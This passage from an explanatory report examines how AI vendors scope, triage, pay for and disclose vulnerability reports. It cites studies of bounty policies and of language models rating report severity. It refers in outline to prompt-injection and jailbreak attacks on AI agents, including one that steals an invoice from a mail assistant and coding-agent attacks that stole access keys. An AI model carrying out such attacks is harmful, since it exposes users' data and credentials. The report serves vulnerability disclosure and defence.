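For those 48, the researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely. The next table shows how often policies put some common problems in or out of scope.

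| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Breaches of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The pattern matches the rules of the four large companies. Vendors more readily accept a problem that the policy describes as a broken security goal than one it describes as odd model behavior. Finders therefore have a practical reason to describe the stolen invoice first and explain the prompt injection afterwards.

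The percentages are easy to misread because the counts are so small. Piao and colleagues report that prompt injection is in scope 71% of the time, but that is ten of 14 mentions in a sample of 264 vendors, most of which had no stated position. The study also covers only what companies wrote, and a vendor with a generous policy may still handle reports badly.

Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI problems, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five excluded problems that staff could not reproduce consistently, so OpenAI's threshold quantifies an objection that other companies had already raised. Two excluded problems they could not patch.

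The researchers also classified 17% of the 264 vendors as proactive, 44% as silent and 39% as restrictive. Of the 103 restrictive vendors, 96 had no reporting channel at all, although the label suggests that they had considered AI reports and refused them. Adding a channel is much easier than changing a policy against AI reports.

The study compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 changes relating to AI between 2018 and August 2025, few of them before 2023. The data predate Google's AI programme and OpenAI's safety bounty, and the share of vendors that mention AI has probably grown since.

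### What the payments show

Google paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products between 2023 and the launch of the new programme in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek. This is a small part of its bounty spending, which came to $12 million across all products in 2024 alone. The AI total doesn't separate hijacked agents from other flaws, and the flaws covered by Google's 2023 rules ranged from prompt attacks to stolen models.

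Microsoft publishes larger and more recent totals for all its products. In the year to June 2026, it paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The year before, it paid $17 million for 1,469 eligible reports from 344 researchers, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months*.

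The number of eligible reports rose by 72% and total payments by about 18%, so the average payment fell from roughly $11,600 to $7,900. Either of two changes could have lowered the average without Microsoft's flaws becoming less serious. The company changed what it would pay for, and SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Program Expanded to Third-Party Code* describes a new rule under which any critical flaw that affects Microsoft's online services can earn a bounty, whoever owns the code. Reports also rose sharply in the second half of the year because of AI.

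Bounties for one kind of flaw can change just as much. In late 2024, Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for inference manipulation in Copilot, and it now offers $8,000. The price list doesn't give a reason. Microsoft may have decided that such flaws were easier to find, less harmful or less useful to hear about, so the lower bounty doesn't show that prompt injection has become less exploitable.

A small bounty doesn't necessarily mean that a vulnerability is hard to exploit. Aonan Guan's attacks on coding agents stole access keys, and Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent as critical, yet The Next Web reports that Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub paid $500. Under Anthropic's current policy, $100 is the discretionary award for a report that leads to a change in the documentation. Anthropic changed its documentation after Guan's report, which may explain the amount. If so, the payment was based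 on the kind of fix Anthropic chose and is little evidence of how easily an attacker could have stolen the keys.

Bounty payments are also a biased measure of exploitability because they don't reflect every working attack. Companies usually pay only the first finder, so ten people discovering the same easy attack look like one discovery. Flaws outside a program's scope earn nothing, however well they work. Low bounties lead skilled researchers to work on other products, and the resulting lack of reports can make a neglected agent look safe. A large payment is decent evidence that a vendor confirmed a serious flaw, but a small payment, or none, is almost no evidence either way.

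### The load of AI-written reports

Triage teams now apply these rules to far more reports than the rules were designed for. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had complained in March about invented bugs and trivial findings (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The pause lasts until the end of the year, and Google plans an update in early 2027 (BriefTea, *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*). It applies to the open-source programme, which is separate from the one for AI products.

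Other companies have restricted who can report and how much. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes a limit on open reports that Apple introduced after unchecked AI findings filled its queue. GitHub divided its bounty into a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). These measures save time, but they may delay a genuine report from someone the company doesn't know.

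At the CVE Program's July forum, Stig Palmquist, representing a network of open-source developers, said that long AI-written submissions make real flaws harder to assess. He wanted finders to send only the detail needed to understand and reproduce the problem, with a demonstration and a proposed fix if possible. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One pointed out that engineers can spend longer deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it.

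Nims's point applies to only some agent flaws. Ana's vendor could, and perhaps should, switch off outgoing mail before measuring the attack's success rate, since switching it off is faster, but it can't retrain its model every time someone finds a new wording. Agent reports are also unusually hard to check, because one failed attempt proves little. Receiving many of them therefore strengthens the case for thresholds like OpenAI's, even though the thresholds exclude some dangerous flaws.

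Some organisations that use AI to find flaws now check the results before they report them. In Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, outside security firms triage Claude's findings and then notify the developers (Anthropic, 2026). This moves the work of filtering out false reports from the recipient to the finder, who is better able to reduce them.

### Using a model to triage

Vendors could also use a language model to triage incoming reports. Researchers have tested models on the two main decisions, whether a report is valid and how severe the flaw is, and found a bias in each.

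In *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek judged the validity of reports accurately overall but struggled to recognise invalid ones, so they tended to accept too many. They improved when the researchers gave them a list of the usual reasons for rejection. When humans made the decisions, reporters with strong reputations got better outcomes than unknown ones, even when their reports were nearly identical.

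In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested how well language models rate severity. From 4,281 public bounty reports, they chose 240 for which the vendor and the finder had agreed on a full set of CVSS answers. Eight language models then scored those 240 reports, with four styles of prompt. The best result matched the agreed severity level 49.58% of the time, compared with 39.17% for answering "medium" to every report.

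The models' mistakes were mostly overestimates. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and the worst scored 91% of them too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. This overrating matters more than overall accuracy because it pushes minor flaws ahead of serious ones in the queue.

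Feng and colleagues trace the errors to three confusions:

- The models treated harm that a report only speculated about as harm that the finder had demonstrated.
- They treated a large amount of damage as a change of Scope, which under CVSS depends on crossing from one security authority to another.
- They filled in missing information with the worst possibility.

Finders have a financial reason to encourage the first of these, since rewards grow with severity. Reports on agents are especially prone to it. Ana's finder would demonstrate the theft of one invoice and then reasonably point out that the assistant could read the whole mailbox. A model that scored the claim about the mailbox as an established fact would rate confidentiality High instead of Low.

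Clearer reports can help models score flaws. In one case, the finder showed that a website let users change their email address without a password. A more advanced model inferred that an attacker could take over accounts, which the finder had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers separated the finder's claims from the observed effect, the same model scored it 4.2. They tried this on only four reports, and it didn't answer the questions that the reports left open.

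The study has limits as a guide to late 2026. Most of the models were old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and newer ones may do better. The agreed scores are also imperfect. For the four reports in the small trial, the researchers compared two published sets of scores, which differed on three of the reports. A vendor also couldn't correct for the bias by subtracting a point or two, since the judge models in SkillVetBench scored malicious skills surprisingly low.

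Some of the errors are easy to remove. Two models chose the right CVSS answers for a flaw that scores 10.0 but then reported 9.8, so a vendor should use ordinary software to calculate the score. For now, a person still needs to make the judgements. HackerOne is testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 for confirming and ranking flaws, but only on its own systems, not its customers' programmes (Salivio, 2026, *HackerOne joins Anthropic cyber defence AI programme*).

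### The path of a report

A report on a flaw like Ana's goes through roughly the same steps at each company, though the order varies.

1. **Submission.** Microsoft takes reports through its own portal and wants the ID of the Copilot conversation, so that staff can look up what happened. Anthropic uses HackerOne, and in May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its separate unpaid programme and directed those reports to the bounty as well.

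2. **Routing.** Somebody decides which team should read the report. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other. Microsoft accepts content problems through the same portal under the label "AI derived harm", but wants flaws in OpenAI's models to go to OpenAI. Google prefers to receive content problems through the feedback tools in its products.

3. **Acknowledgement.** Anthropic promises a reply within three business days. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* advises every programme to publish a target for deciding whether a report is valid. Google's older rules warned that abuse reports could take more than a week, because staff had to study what would motivate an attacker.

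4. **Reproduction.** An engineer repeats the attack. OpenAI needs it to work half the time, while Microsoft and Anthropic give no rate. Ana's finder should send a count of trials and successes with the report.

5. **Checking for duplicates.** Anthropic pays one bounty for all the flaws that arise from a single underlying issue. That is simple for a missing check in code. For an agent, a strict reader could trace every injection to the model's inability to separate instructions from data, and a generous one could treat each route into the agent as a separate issue.

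6. **Severity.** Microsoft uses its table. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* tells programmes to start with a system such as CVSS and then adjust for the actual effect on the business. HackerOne also encourages staff to explain their score to the finder and ask for evidence of anything worse, which is the best opportunity to correct a rating before it becomes public.

7. **Payment.** Google's panel compares its reward tables for security and abuse and pays the higher amount. Microsoft may publicly thank a finder whose report earns no money but leads to a repair.

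8. **Repair and disclosure.** The vendor changes the model, the product or only the documentation. Anthropic supports publication but asks finders to wait for its written confirmation, so the company has some control over when customers learn of the flaw.
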